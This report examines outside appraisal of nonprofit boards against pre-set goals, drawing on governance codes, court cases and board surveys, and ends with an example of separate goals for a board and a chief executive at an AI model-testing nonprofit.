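# Outside appraisal of nonprofit and AI safety boards against goals set in advance

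## Why nonprofit boards go unreviewed and what has been proposed

A nonprofit's board is the group of people who legally control it. Americans usually call its members directors, and British charities call them trustees. The board approves the budget and can appoint or dismiss the chief executive, but in many nonprofits nobody outside the board can dismiss the board. One possible remedy is outside appraisal, in which people who do not currently serve on the board or work for the organisation regularly compare the board's performance with written goals set in advance. The question matters beyond charities because nonprofit boards and trusts hold power over some of the companies that build the most capable AI models.

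Lawyers Alliance (2022), in a guide for nonprofits, describes a board that delegates daily operations to officers and staff and keeps a supervisory role. Holden Karnofsky (2022), in *Nonprofit Boards are Weird*, describes a typical board as three to ten people, most with jobs elsewhere, who meet every few months and follow an agenda that the staff largely drew up. They could close the organisation at any time by majority vote, but their votes are rarely much more than a formality, and many employees have never spoken to any of them.

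### Who can remove a director

A company's shareholders elect its board and can replace it when they dislike the results. In some nonprofits, voting members play a similar role. The rest have self-perpetuating boards, in which the sitting directors choose their own successors and only they can remove one another. Most nonprofit boards are self-perpetuating, according to the Nonprofit Law Blog's *Starting a Nonprofit*, and American state laws generally let directors vote for their own re-election, though an organisation can set term limits.

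Most US states let a nonprofit's founders choose between a democratic membership and an all-powerful self-perpetuating board, as Dana Brakman Reiser explains in *Dismembering Civil Society*. The founders choose before anyone has cause for complaint, and a board that later wanted its seats to be elected would usually have to vote to give up its own power.

Elections also have problems. In effective altruism (EA), a community that tries to work out how to do the most good with its money and careers, members of most national associations with paid staff elect their boards every year or two. A supporter of that practice, replying to Karnofsky, conceded that the average member often can't tell how well a director has done and may vote for charisma. Karnofsky answered that for many nonprofits it isn't clear who should get a vote. A charity that hands out malaria nets has donors, employees and recipients,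 and none of these groups is obviously the electorate.

State attorneys general can step in when a nonprofit board fails, but they seldom do. Pennsylvania's Office of Attorney General (2018) tells directors that it has a duty to protect the public's interest in charitable assets, and other American states give their attorneys general comparable authority. *Members as Monitors*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, calls the threat of regulatory enforcement vanishingly rare and describes directors who otherwise "answer to nobody".

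Directors can sometimes sue one another, and in California a director who loses her seat after suing can continue the case. Debra Turner sat on the five-person board of the Conrad Prebys Foundation. In May 2017 she sued the other four directors over their handling of a $15 million settlement with the founder's disinherited son. At the board's elections that November, the four defendants nominated and seconded one another, nobody nominated Turner, and she lost her seat. Two lower courts threw out her case because she was no longer a director, but the California Supreme Court reversed them in *Turner v. Victoria* (2023). Chief Justice Guerrero reasoned that accused directors could otherwise end a lawsuit by voting out whoever brought it, and that the attorney general could not handle all the enforcement alone.

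So a former director in California can finish a suit that she started while in office. The court had not yet tested Turner's allegations, and under its reading of the statutes, a plaintiff must still hold a seat on the day she sues. The grounds for removal are a bigger limit. Californian judges can remove a director for fraud, dishonesty, gross abuse of authority or breach of legal duty. A board that obeys the law, reads its papers and achieves very little in ten years has probably done none of those things.

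Funding often gives more power over a nonprofit than a board seat does. Julia Wise (2023), in *Advice for EA boards*, points out that some EA organisations get most of their income from a single funder, Open Philanthropy, which could force a change of leadership by threatening to withdraw its money, even without a board seat. Some funders also take a seat. *It is good for EA funders to have seats on boards* defends this practice, arguing that a funder on the board can ask questions when a decision comes up instead of waiting for the next funding meeting. The drawback, as Wise notes, is that directors and staff may hold back in front of someone from the organisation that funds them.

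### Three different things to appraise

"Reviewing the board" can mean several different things. A review of the chief executive covers their achievements and how well they managed. A review of a single director covers whether they attend meetings, prepare, and challenge the chief executive when it matters. A review of the whole board covers whether the group supervised the executive properly, anticipated major risks and dealt with its own weak members. A board of diligent directors can still fail as a group, because each may assume that someone else is checking the accounts.

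According to boards, the chief executive gets reviewed most. In 2010 Virginia Esposito interviewed 60 chief executives of family foundations, and most told her that their boards gave them no formal performance review. When her organisation asked board chairs whether they evaluated the chief executive every year, most said yes. The National Center for Family Philanthropy's *Performance Review* (2012) attributes part of this difference to the word "formal", since some chairs may count a friendly lunch in December as a formal review.

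A larger survey points the same way. Shana Lynch (2015) reported the answers of 924 nonprofit directors to questions from David Larcker and colleagues at Stanford's business school. Four in five said that their board formally evaluated the executive director, yet 39% set no performance targets for that person. Some of the other answers sit oddly together:

| What the directors said | Share |
|---|---|
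| Satisfied with the executive director's performance | 87% |
| Satisfied with the organisation's overall performance | 85% |
| Little or no confidence that the data they review measure success accurately | 46% |
| Do not think their board can evaluate the organisation's performance | 32% |
| Do not compare performance with a peer group | 57% |

Many of these directors must have been content with results they doubted they could measure. William Meehan, one of the researchers, blames human nature in small groups, where people don't like to hold themselves to account and nobody wants to be the one who admits to not understanding. The directors were describing their own boards, so their answers are, if anything, likely to be too favorable.

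Reviews of the board itself are rarer. In the same survey, 36% of boards never evaluated their own performance. Larcker's group recommended that every board regularly assess each member and the board as a whole, and not renew members who don't perform. *Self-Evaluation for Nonprofit Boards*, a 2011 article in the magazine Nonprofit World, advises the full board to meet every two to three years and ask whether it met its measurable targets on time, and if not, why not. This process judges the board against goals set in advance, but the board does the judging itself, and on a self-perpetuating board nobody else has standing to challenge the result.

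### Karnofsky's diagnosis

When Karnofsky wrote his essay, he sat on five boards, including Open Philanthropy's, and had dealt with many more as a grantmaker. He names no real cases, presumably out of tact, so his argument rests on his experience and reasoning.

He starts from the general view that one person should own any job that matters. The owner has the power to make the decisions and enough time to make them well. Everybody agrees that the owner will get the credit or blame, and the owner faces consequences if the job goes badly. The chief executive of an ordinary company roughly fits this description, and so do the managers underneath.

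A nonprofit board has full power, but its members spend only a few hours a year on the role and tend to know little about the organisation, so engagement is low. It is often unclear which member should be watching what, and at critical moments everybody waits for somebody else. The board as a group may not know what it is responsible for either. A company's directors know that they are supposed to increase its financial value, whereas a nonprofit's directors have a mission statement, which they may interpret differently. Karnofsky imagines a charity whose mission is to help animals everywhere. If one director takes this to mean as many animals as possible, which points towards farm animals, and another takes it to mean the sort of animals the charity has always helped, they will judge the same chief executive quite differently.

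Finally, he thinks nonprofit directors have almost no accountability, since only the other directors can remove them. Company boards share the low engagement and some of the confusion about who does what, but they answer to shareholders. He guesses that company boards are about half as weird as nonprofit boards.

Nonprofits also often recruit directors because they are famous, give a lot of money, or will bring in donors, rather than for their ability to do the job. Many of these directors have little time and don't want conflict. Hardly anyone has a theory of what a director's job is, either. Karnofsky skimmed about ten books on boards and found one he thought was pretty good, Ram Charan's *Boards That Lead*, which is about companies. When he interviewed prospective directors and asked how they would know whether a chief executive was doing well, they mostly said they didn't know and asked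 what he thought.

The Stanford survey partly supports Karnofsky's account. About half of the directors didn't think their colleagues were very engaged, and 27% didn't think their colleagues had a strong understanding of the mission and strategy. But the survey can't show that a lack of accountability causes these problems. Many directors are volunteers who joined because they care about the cause, which may motivate them in some of the ways that fear of dismissal motivates people elsewhere. One reader who had served on about ten boards replied to Karnofsky that he was describing *badly governed* boards, and guessed that these made up between 30% and 70% of the total. The reader also pointed out that an organisation's founding documents can give outsiders the power to remove directors, so the gap in accountability is a choice. Karnofsky broadly agreed, but said he had hardly seen it done.

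Since directors have so little time, he proposes that they spend it on the few things nobody else can do, the first of which is evaluating the chief executive. Poor leadership at a company tends to show up in the accounts eventually, but a nonprofit's chief executive can raise plenty of money while doing a horrible job at the mission, and if the board doesn't notice, perhaps nobody will. In his view, the best single test of a director is whether they would get the chief executive replaced when, and only when, that would serve the mission.

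The board should also refuse to defer to the chief executive on anything that shrinks the board's own power, on risks that no successor could undo, and on who sits on the board. Karnofsky offers rough thresholds for what deserves the directors' attention:

- a financial decision that raises the chance of the organisation running out of money by ten percentage points or more
- a transfer of a third or more of its valuable assets to a body the board doesn't control
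- a doubling or halving of the workforce

On nearly everything else, directors should offer advice and get out of the way.

He borrows a scheme from the technology investor Reid Hoffman that classes a board's stance towards its chief executive as green, yellow or red. Green means that the chief executive decides and the board advises. Red means that the board has resolved to find a replacement. Yellow means that the board has doubts. Inexperienced boards slide into yellow and stay there for years. Under the scheme, the directors must agree how long yellow will last and what would end it. These conditions are, in effect, goals set in advance for one person over a short period.

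Karnofsky thought board members should regularly assess each other and the board as a whole, but he had rarely seen this done and could not point to a version with a track record of working well. His proposal also doesn't resolve his own complaint about accountability, because directors would still be assessing directors. The reader who had experience with ten boards went further, suggesting that the bylaws could require the board to accept assessment by staff, the chief executive and anyone else who deals with it. Karnofsky called such measures partial fixes that are often worth having but often bring challenges of their own. The following year, Wise interviewed board members and staff inside and outside EA and found no consensus on which reforms should come first.

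### Reviewers from outside

About a decade earlier, Aaron Hurst had proposed using outside reviewers, a model he took from universities. His short article *Social Sector Peer Evaluation* appeared in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, apparently in 2012.

Many universities periodically review each academic department. First, an internal panel, which may include professors, administrators and alumni, writes an assessment. Then the university recruits a team of outside academics. In Hurst's example, the team for a University of Texas department might come from Alabama, Harvard, Tulane and New York University. The team reads the internal assessment, visits for several days, talks to students, staff and people in the surrounding community, and writes a report. The head of the department uses the report in drawing up the next strategic plan.

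Hurst proposes that every three years a nonprofit invite three to five leaders of comparable organisations in other parts of the country to assess its work, including its programmes, structure, fundraising and board engagement. He thinks boards depend too heavily on their own executive director to tell them what is possible or what counts as effective. Nonprofits have no activist investors to challenge them, as companies do, and the press rarely examines them. A few well-informed leaders from elsewhere could give the board a second opinion. He also expects the reviewers to gain new ideas and useful contacts.

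This would help with directors' lack of information, which is a large part of Karnofsky's complaint. A director who puts in a few hours a year can't easily tell whether a programme that costs $400 per person is cheap or scandalously expensive, but someone who runs a similar programme in another state can. The proposal does less about directors' power, because Hurst gives the reviewers no authority and no public audience. His reviewers also don't start from promises the organisation made earlier. Their opinion of the organisation would be useful, but a board could miss every goal it set and still get a warm write-up. Hurst concedes that the university process looks slow and expensive and doesn't necessarily focus on outcomes. He reports no trial of the nonprofit version.

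Leap Ambassadors' *CEO Insights* (2019) describes a similar effort for chief executives. An anonymous executive director, after some forty years of what he considered poor supervision, offered himself as a test case for evaluation by other nonprofit leaders. He said boards know so little because executives have an incentive to tell them as little as possible, since an uninformed board leaves the executive more independent. Chip Edelsberg, a former foundation head, objected that a board should never give away its duty to assess the chief executive, however inept the board may be, and wanted at least one director on the panel. Alexa Cortes Culwell, a consultant, preferred to build up the board's own ability and suggested a working group that could include outsiders. The executive director replied that this takes a long time. Seven colleagues had volunteered to take part when the account appeared.

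Both objectors have a point. He had not yet put the idea to his board, and an appraisal an executive arranges for himself, with colleagues who volunteered, is closer to coaching. It becomes a check on him only if the board commissions it and reads the result.

Other proposals aim to catch wrongdoing. ArtsJournal's *Nonprofit arts orgs and the boards that love them* (2012) relays several from a critic named Eisenberg: every nonprofit with a budget over $5 million might appoint an inspector general or ethics officer, an independent ombudsman could hear complaints from whistleblowers, or a committee of citizens could raise possible infractions with boards. Readers were scornful. One predicted that an ethics officer would be paid $2 million a year and expected mainly not to object to anyone's salary. Another asked who would oversee the ethics officers once one of them cheated. The first objection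 seems to me the better one, because it concerns who hires and pays the reviewer. The second is less worrying than it sounds, because a reviewer can be useful without being more honest than the board, as long as they lose nothing by reporting a failure.

Nobody seems to have worked out a proposal for former board members to return and judge the board they served on. Some passing suggestions could include them, such as the alumni on the universities' internal panels or the "anyone else" in the reader's list of possible assessors. Former members would know the organisation far better than Hurst's visitors, but old friendships and grudges could bias their judgment.

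### When a formal review isn't worth it

One reader of Karnofsky's essay doubted that the board was the only check on a chief executive. The reader wrote that large funders of small organisations have enormous power over them and often investigate so thoroughly that people complain. This is a strong objection for a small group with one main backer, because the backer has already read the plans and can end the organisation by not renewing a grant.

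*Unweirding Boards*, a post in a series about governance in EA organisations, describes funders who put their effort into choosing what to support and then largely expect the recipients to govern themselves. As a result, few people may check whether an organisation does what it said it would once it has the money. A funder deciding on a grant is also judging what the next sum of money will achieve, and it can do that without finding out whether the directors did their job. An organisation that relies on thousands of small donations, an endowment or sales has no single funder with the leverage to investigate it.

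The same reader argued that many nonprofits begin as one person's mission, and that if the founder leaves, the likely result is a "zombie org" that survives only briefly. On this view, the board should close the organisation and pass on the remaining money in an orderly way when its donors would want that, and otherwise support the founder or keep quiet. It is unclear what use a verdict on the founder would be if the board can't replace them.

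*Unweirding Boards* replies that founders should have clear objectives and regular appraisals like any other employee, and that only a governing body with real power can remove one who underperforms. That may not persuade someone who thinks the organisation could not survive without its founder. But even the founder objection leaves the board to decide whether to close the organisation, and *Unweirding Boards* would have it decide by criteria agreed beforehand. To apply those criteria, directors need to know whether the work is succeeding, which they can learn from an appraisal even if the only choices are to carry on or to stop. The objection also weakens as an organisation grows and acquires people who could run it.

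Reviews also take time and effort. Karnofsky himself thinks that a year-old nonprofit with three employees shouldn't put much energy into building a great board, let alone reviewing one. He thinks two or three people whom the founder trusts are enough, provided the founder would also trust them to fire him or her if necessary. Boards take up staff time even without reviews. Wise collected estimates from two organisations with around 40 staff, and one put the work of coordinating its board at about 6 hours a month and the other at 20. Hurst's scheme would add to this. Four visiting leaders for three days is twelve working days of senior people's time before any writing begins, which is far too much for a charity with three employees.

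Karnofsky suggests deciding how much to invest in a board by asking what the worst outcome would be if it stayed disengaged and never held the chief executive to account. If the worst outcome is a modest budget spent badly, a large investment in the board may not be worth it, and the more demanding practices can wait until more is at stake.

The test concerns harm, and headcount is only a rough guide to harm. A three-person charity that places children with foster families clearly fails, as does a small laboratory that keeps dangerous pathogens, while a museum with two hundred employees and an inattentive board might pass. If the founder and two or three trusted friends answer on their own, they will usually find that the worst case is mild. They may be right, but they are the people a review would examine. A funder or a regulator could ask them to answer the same question in writing.

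## Existing review rules and the evidence on their effects

Regulators and governance bodies in Britain and New Zealand expect many boards to have a review every three years. Their rules differ on whether an outsider must carry it out, and none requires anyone to compare the board's performance with goals set in advance.

| | Charity Governance Code (UK, 2025) | Corporate Governance Code, Provision 21 (UK) | Governance review duty (New Zealand) |
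|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Large charities | FTSE 350 companies | All registered charities |
| Force | Voluntary | Comply, or publish an explanation | Compulsory |
| How often | Every three years | At least every three years | At least every three years |
| Who reviews | An external evaluator | An outsider whom the chair selects | The charity itself |
| What the review covers | The board's effectiveness | How the board and its directors work | Whether governance procedures still work well |
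| Goals fixed beforehand | No requirement | No requirement | No requirement |

### What the rules require

The Good Governance Steering Group, a voluntary group drawn from across the charity sector, wrote the *Charity Governance Code* (2025). Under the last of its eight principles, board effectiveness, the code recommends external evaluation only for large charities, though it gives no threshold for "large". Every charity should have an agreed process for reviewing its board, ideally each year, and for reviewing the chair and individual trustees, but smaller charities can do all of this without an outsider.

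Following the code is optional. A charity that follows it should explain its board evaluation process in its annual report, but does not have to publish the findings. A donor might learn that a consultant interviewed the trustees, but not how the consultant assessed them.

Other parts of the code contain most of what an appraisal against pre-set goals would need. Under the principle on organisational purpose, the Good Governance Steering Group recommends that boards agree a strategy with clear aims for a specific period and a method for monitoring progress. The evidence it suggests includes performance indicators, measures of impact and, for charities with staff, records of the objectives that the chair and chief executive have set. A large charity that followed the whole code would therefore already have its aims in writing when the external evaluator arrived. The guidance on board effectiveness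 does not include a requirement for the evaluator to consult those aims, but the trustees could add one in a single sentence of the evaluator's instructions.

British listed companies have had a similar rule for longer. Pitcher's *The Independent External Board Review Scorecard* dates it to the 2010 edition of the corporate code, which followed the financial crisis. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which publishes the code, expects companies to apply its broad principles but lets them depart from the detailed provisions if they explain why, an arrangement known as "comply or explain". According to the FRC's *Corporate Governance Code Guidance* (2024), Provision 21 recommends that companies in the FTSE 350, an index of the largest companies on the London Stock Exchange, have an outsider facilitate a board review at least every three years. The FRC encourages smaller companies to do the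 same.

The chair has overall responsibility for the process, including selecting the reviewer and agreeing the review's objectives and scope. These are objectives for the review itself, such as finding out whether the board has the right skills, rather than promises the board made three years earlier and must now answer for.

Cranswick's *Board Performance Evaluation* shows how this works at one company, a British food producer. Cranswick had its three-yearly review in late 2025 and early 2026. The chairman and the company secretary led a tender to find a reviewer, with support from the non-executive directors, and the company appointed Ffion Hague of Independent Board Evaluation. Cranswick describes her as independent of the company. The process looks like what the FRC had in mind, but the chairman still helped to choose the person who would assess his board.

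The FRC lists sixteen things a reviewer might consider, almost all of which concern how the board works. They include the mix of skills on the board, the relationship between the chair and the chief executive, the quality and timing of papers, and the time allowed for discussing proposals. The item closest to results is a suggestion that the reviewer might draw on key decisions from the year when looking at how the board makes decisions, but a reviewer could cover all sixteen without assessing whether those decisions turned out well.

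For a listed company this may not matter much, because shareholders can judge the results from the accounts and vote on the directors. A nonprofit with a self-perpetuating board lacks both checks, so if it copied the company review, it would leave out the judgment of results that shareholders make for themselves.

The FRC does suggest that a company may find it useful to examine how well it acted on its last review. If a reviewer in 2023 told the board to recruit a director who understands cyber security, the reviewer in 2026 can check whether it did. The old recommendations then serve as goals set in advance, although they concern the board's habits and membership and came from the reviewer rather than the board. Publication helps with this check. According to Forvis Mazars' *Board performance review*, the company's annual report should describe the review's outcomes and the resulting actions,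 and name the reviewer and any connection the reviewer has to the company.

From January 2025 the regulator also replaced the term "board evaluation" with "board performance review", as the FRC's *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024 Key Changes* records. Although the newer term sounds a little tougher, the guidance treats the review as feedback to help a board improve, and it recommends that the findings be constructive and forward-looking. This is different from judging whether the directors did what they undertook to do.

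New Zealand's rule is compulsory but much lighter. Charities Services' *Governance review requirements* (2026) requires every registered charity to review its governance procedures at least every three years, in whatever way suits it. For a small charity, a simple board discussion is enough. Each charity then confirms the review to the regulator, gives the date, and sends a copy of its rules if it has changed them. It doesn't have to send anything else, so the regulator learns little about what the review found.

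Still, this duty applies to boards that would never volunteer for a review. Charities also have to tick a box to say whether they did the review, and a trustee who wants a proper discussion can point to the box. Charities Services advises charities to keep their review records. Funders could already ask for these records, and an outsider who later appraised the board could use them to see which problems it knew about and when.

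### How common reviews are

The available counts are old, or come from people who volunteered to answer. The Stanford survey found in 2015 that 36% of boards had never evaluated themselves, but it doesn't show how many of the other 64% had ever brought in an outsider to do so.

BoardSource, an American organisation that trains and supports nonprofit boards, has studied them since 1994. More than 800 nonprofits responded to its survey in the summer of 2014, and their boards received an average grade of B minus (*Leading with Intent*, 2015). According to BoardSource's *What is Leading with Intent?*, the newest published findings as of July 2026 came from a 2023 survey, and the next survey was still collecting responses.

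BoardSource's *Survey collection* describes the 2026 round of that survey as a non-random convenience sample, open to any nonprofit chief executive or board chair between June and August. Chairs of disorganized boards are probably less likely than most to fill in a questionnaire about governance, so if the survey measures how many boards review themselves, the figure will probably be too high for nonprofits in general.

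Foundation boards may be ahead of other nonprofit boards in assessing themselves. C3 Nonprofit Consulting Group, a consultancy, announced in June 2026 that self-assessment had become widespread among the American foundation boards it surveyed, and that 75% of foundations limited how long directors could serve. Foundations have endowments and often staff to organise reviews, so they are a poor guide to what a local food bank does. The survey may also have drawn mostly on foundations that are inclined to hire consultants.

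New Zealand's returns could eventually give a better count than any of these surveys, because every registered charity has to say whether it has reviewed its governance in the past three years. Charities Services could publish the share that said yes, broken down by charity size. This count would not distinguish a ten-minute chat from a month of interviews.

### Whether reviews improve boards

A convincing test would start with a few hundred boards willing to be reviewed. Researchers would randomly pick half for review, and people with no stake in the outcome would measure all of the boards a couple of years later. A cheaper study would measure the same boards before and after a review. Much of the research on nonprofit boards addresses an easier question, usually whether boards that follow good practice also rate their own performance highly.

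*The effect of an online self-assessment tool on nonprofit board performance* (Harrison and Murray, 2015) examines what happens after a board assesses itself with the Board Check-Up, an online questionnaire. Directors identify symptoms of trouble, discuss their causes, and then decide on a treatment. *Guidelines for Improving the Effectiveness of Boards of Directors of Nonprofit Organizations*, which summarises research on the tool, reports that some boards made no changes afterwards, and that boards changed their meetings more often than their culture or leadership.

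That pattern is plausible because a board can easily decide to send out its papers a week earlier, but directors who are afraid of their chair can't simply decide to stop, particularly if the chair is leading the discussion of the questionnaire. Better meetings are still worth having when directors give only a few hours a year to the job. But a board can run excellent meetings about the wrong things, and a count of changes doesn't show whether the charity's work improved. The same *Guidelines* recommend taking the Check-Up regularly and using it to start a deeper discussion, which suggests that the Check-Up's makers don't expect much from filling in the form once.

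A larger study used BoardSource's own questionnaire, which thousands of boards have completed over more than thirty years. Carman and Millesen (2023), in *Using Self-Assessments to Improve Board Performance and Build Nonprofit Capacity*, analysed answers from 156 American nonprofits that chose to complete it between May 2013 and June 2015. The respondents were 2,512 directors and the 156 chief executives. The organisations' annual budgets ranged from $5,000 to almost $70 million.

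Everyone rated their board on 66 questions, and the researchers added up the answers to form nine scales, such as setting direction, financial oversight and running productive meetings. The chief executives also reported which recommended practices their organisation followed. Carman and Millesen used regression to test whether boards that followed a practice got higher ratings, after allowing for the organisation's revenue, age, field and board size.

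| Practice | Scales (of nine) on which directors gave higher ratings | Scales on which chief executives did |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating the chief executive | 9 | 8 |
| Having a written strategic plan | 4 | 4 |
| Strong internal controls | 2 | 7 |
| Clarifying directors' roles, for example by induction | 2 | 1 |
| More directors donating money | 0 | 1 |

Evaluating the chief executive stands out, with standardised coefficients of 0.20 to 0.33 in the directors' ratings. A board one standard deviation higher on this practice tended to rate itself a fifth to a third of a standard deviation higher. The practice consisted of an annual evaluation, a formal written review and an occasional look at what comparable organisations pay, none of which involves targets. Many boards in the Stanford survey evaluated their executive director without setting targets, so many of the boards that scored well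 here may have judged their chief executive on general impressions.

The correlation with the directors' ratings is stronger evidence than usual because the chief executive reported whether the evaluation took place and the directors scored the board, whereas the same person usually supplies both measures. It also helps that the association appears in all nine scales, including ones that have little to do with the chief executive, such as how productive the meetings are.

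But one of the nine scales measures how well the board supervises and evaluates its chief executive, and it naturally has the strongest association. Boards that evaluated the chief executive also tended to have strong internal controls (a correlation of 0.46) and more revenue (0.31). The regression controls for both, but not for everything else that competent people do. A conscientious treasurer who joins a board may introduce the annual appraisal, tidy up the accounts and shorten the meetings in the same year, and the regression would then attribute the effects of the treasurer's other work to the appraisal.

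All 156 organisations had taken the self-assessment, and the study measured each of them only once. It compares practices among these boards, so it can't show that taking a self-assessment improves anything, despite its title. Its findings on strategic plans are relevant to goals set in advance, since most nonprofits would write those goals in a plan. Directors with a written plan rated their board higher on four scales, including setting direction, as one would expect.

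### Directors rating themselves

Most of these numbers come from people describing their own work, and such scores can vary with the person's role. People use the Governance Wheel, a tool from the British voluntary-sector membership body NCVO, to score their organisation from 1 to 10 on each of eight principles in an earlier edition of the charity code. NCVO's *Governance in Focus* (2025) draws on 816 people in 70 organisations who used the tool between 2022 and 2025. The 334 trustees gave an average score of 7.09, compared with 6.47 from the 130 staff.

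The gap was widest on integrity, leadership, and equality, diversity and inclusion, where trustees typically scored their organisations 10 to 15% higher than staff did. Trustees ranked integrity first of the eight principles, while staff ranked it fifth. People who discussed the results with NCVO often explained that staff carry out the changes and see how slowly things move, whereas trustees are involved at certain points in the year and notice the progress since last time.

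Staff aren't neutral either. An employee who has just lost an argument about pay may score the board harshly. NCVO also urges caution because the sample becomes small once the answers are split by organisation and role. Still, the people who see the organisation every day gave the lower scores, so a self-assessment filled in only by trustees gives the board a more flattering result.

NCVO also found that organisations with more agreement among respondents tended to have higher scores, and reads this as a sign that shared understanding goes with stronger governance. The pattern may be partly arithmetic, since scores close to 10 have little room to vary. People may also agree because the group includes no one with a different view, a possibility NCVO raises when discussing diversity.

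The *Charity Board Leadership Study 2025*, by Singapore's National Volunteer & Philanthropy Centre (NVPC), was larger and used a more elaborate model. NVPC surveyed 126 charities between July 2024 and April 2025 and analysed responses from 1,140 board members at 114 of them. It kept only charities where at least 80% of the board had answered, which is a strength because the results don't rest on each board's keenest members. NVPC asked directors about five qualities of the board, such as its culture and the time members could give, and about three of its jobs (oversight, strategic direction and promoting the charity). The five qualities explained up to 59.6% of the variation in how well directors performed these jobs.

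That is a very high figure for a study of human behaviour, most likely because the same directors answered both sets of questions. Personal passion for the cause had the most influence, about five times the average of the other factors. But the oversight score came from only two items, in which directors rated their own contribution to legal duties and good governance and how important they thought these were. A director who cares deeply about the charity will tend to say that governance is important and that she contributes a lot to it, and the survey would give the same result whether or not she was right.

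Directors whose family or friends had played a part in their recruitment reported weaker oversight. These directors have no obvious reason to rate themselves low, so this finding deserves more weight than the one about passion, which vanity could more easily explain. It also matters for self-perpetuating boards, whose members are likely to think first of people they know when they fill a seat.

NVPC acknowledges the limits of its tool, calling it a "180-degree" evaluation because it records only the board's view of itself and leaves out everyone else who deals with the charity. The tool scores each quality out of 100 and compares the board with the average for participating charities, so the benchmark depends on how other boards rate themselves. If most boards overrate themselves by ten points, a modest board that rates itself accurately will be marked as needing improvement.

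The questionnaires can also mislead in the other direction. Suppose directors score their financial oversight at 8 out of 10, then learn during a review that they should have been reading the auditor's letters. The following year they read the letters but give themselves a 6. A before-and-after study that relied on self-ratings would record the review as a failure, even though the board had improved.

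Bringing in outside raters would help with all of this, but it could make directors less honest. NVPC promises not to use the data to check compliance and not to pass identifiable answers to regulators without the charity's consent, so directors who know this have less reason to pretend. If a funder could see the scores and cut a grant because of them, directors would probably give themselves much higher marks in the next round. So a private questionnaire may be the right tool for directors who want to find their own weak points, but it is a poor way for anyone else to judge them. An outside appraisal needs evidence that directors can't improve just by rating themselves higher.

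The scoring can also hide what directors don't know. In the BoardSource data, a "don't know" answer received 3 points, while "fair" received 2, so a board whose members didn't know how it was doing would have outscored one whose members knew it was only fair. Averages can hide disagreement too. Carman and Millesen describe one organisation whose three directors rated its direction at 14, 18 and 23 out of 30, while the chief executive gave it 13. The directors' average of 18.3 makes the board look middling and obscures differences that the four of them should probably discuss.

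### Boards that volunteer

Boards that agree to a review are usually not the ones people worry about. The 156 nonprofits in the BoardSource study volunteered, and the 70 in NCVO's data took part in governance exercises with a facilitator. Presumably most of them had someone who cared about governance and colleagues willing to go along. If these boards are better than average, the review may not be the reason.

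Volunteering can also bias the results in the opposite direction. The FRC says an external review may be useful when a board has a known problem that needs tactful handling, or when outsiders think the board is ineffective. Some boards will therefore hire a reviewer because they are in trouble. Simply comparing reviewed and unreviewed boards could then make reviews appear to harm boards, just as comparing people in and out of hospital could make hospitals appear to cause illness.

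Average ratings on NCVO's tool rose slightly between 2022 and 2025, and every principle except equality, diversity and inclusion reached the band NCVO calls "competence". The rise may not show the steady progress in the sector that NCVO sees in it, because organisations chose when to use the tool. If those that used it in 2025 differed from those in 2022, the averages could rise without any charity improving.

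Compulsory reviews avoid part of this problem, because bad boards can't opt out. The company rule, Provision 21, applies to the FTSE 350, while the FRC only encourages smaller companies to follow it. Companies just inside and just outside the index are about the same size, so a researcher could compare how the two groups' boards fared and attribute some of any difference to the reviews. The comparison would be rough, since companies move in and out of the index and some of the smaller ones hire reviewers anyway. The charity code doesn't allow a similar comparison, because nobody has defined "large".

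The people closest to company board reviews have mixed views of them. Pitcher, who writes as a practitioner, says that boards have become more independent and effective since 2010, but she credits a group of changes that reinforced one another, including external reviews and a major upgrade of the code itself. In PwC's *Board effectiveness*, a survey of senior company executives, 41% rated their board excellent or good, the highest share in the series, and 90% saw room to improve how the board assesses itself. Executives have their own reasons to criticize the people who supervise them, but 90% is still a high share for a process that has been standard advice for years.

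All of this research judges a review by whether the board improves afterward. A funder may want an outside appraisal for a different purpose. If an appraisal finds that a board missed four of its five goals and never discussed why, the funder can move its money, and the appraisal will have been useful even if the directors learn nothing. An appraisal used this way should be judged by whether its verdict is accurate and whether anyone acts on it. Neither a high questionnaire score nor a board's own report that its meetings have improved can show that.

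## Setting goals that can be judged later

An outsider can judge whether a board met its goals only if those goals are specific enough to miss. Mission statements rarely are. An organisation that sets out to "reduce risk from AI" has not specified a deadline, a person responsible or a result that would count as failure, so almost any year's work will seem to fit.

Charities Services, the New Zealand regulator, asks boards in its *Governance review checklist* (2026) whether they have a simple plan or goals for the next one to three years and whether they track progress. It then advises them to record each agreed action with an owner, a timeframe and a priority. This is probably enough for a village hall committee's internal use, and the regulator offers the checklist only as a discussion tool.

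An outside reviewer also needs to know what evidence will count, how good the result has to be, and how the goal may change. If nobody settles the evidence beforehand, the chief executive can choose it at the end of the year, after seeing which figures look best. If there is no threshold, "we made good progress" always passes. Without a rule for changes, a board can quietly replace a goal it is about to miss.

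### One aim, two goals

Imagine a nonprofit that tests new AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and warns the developers about what it finds. Its mission is to reduce risk from AI. The board might turn that into one goal for the chief executive and a different one for itself:

| | Chief executive's goal | Board's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Test every new model from the five largest developers and send each developer the results | Decide what to do about every serious warning from the staff |
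| Owner | The chief executive | The director who chairs the risk committee |
| Date | Within 30 days of each release, until December 2027 | Within 14 days of each warning, until December 2027 |
| Evidence | Dated test reports and the developers' receipts | The staff's own list of warnings, checked against the board's minutes |
| Threshold | 90% of releases tested on time | A written answer with reasons to every warning, 90% of them on time |
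| Changes | The board may change the goal if it logs the reason | The board may change the goal if it logs the reason and tells the outside reviewer within a week |

The numbers are invented, but the division of work between the board and the chief executive matters. If the board adopted the chief executive's goal as its own, it would get credit for the staff's diligence and might start trying to do the staff's job. With separate goals, the board can do well in a year when the chief executive does badly. For example, if the tests keep arriving late, but by June the directors have noticed, demanded a plan and started looking for a new chief executive, the board has done its job. The board can also do badly when the chief executive does well, for instance if the staff produce excellent reports and no director reads them.

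The staff keep the list of warnings because a board that kept its own list could leave out warnings it had ignored. The whole board votes on what to do, but one director is responsible for the goal and for raising the subject.

### Outputs, outcomes and decisions

The chief executive's goal in this example is an output goal, which counts work done. An outcome goal concerns what changed as a result, such as developers fixing 60% of reported serious weaknesses within three months. A decision-quality goal concerns how well people decided, given what they knew at the time. For example, a board might promise that before any irreversible decision it will read a paper setting out the alternatives, the main risk and the best argument against going ahead.

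The consultancy McKinsey's *Nonprofit Board Self Assessment Tool* (2016) is a questionnaire with four grades, from "poor" to "distinctive". A board whose goals mostly count activity, such as meals served, gets the second-lowest grade for its performance measures. For the top grade, it must also set outcome goals over one to three years and consider comparable institutions' performance when choosing its targets.

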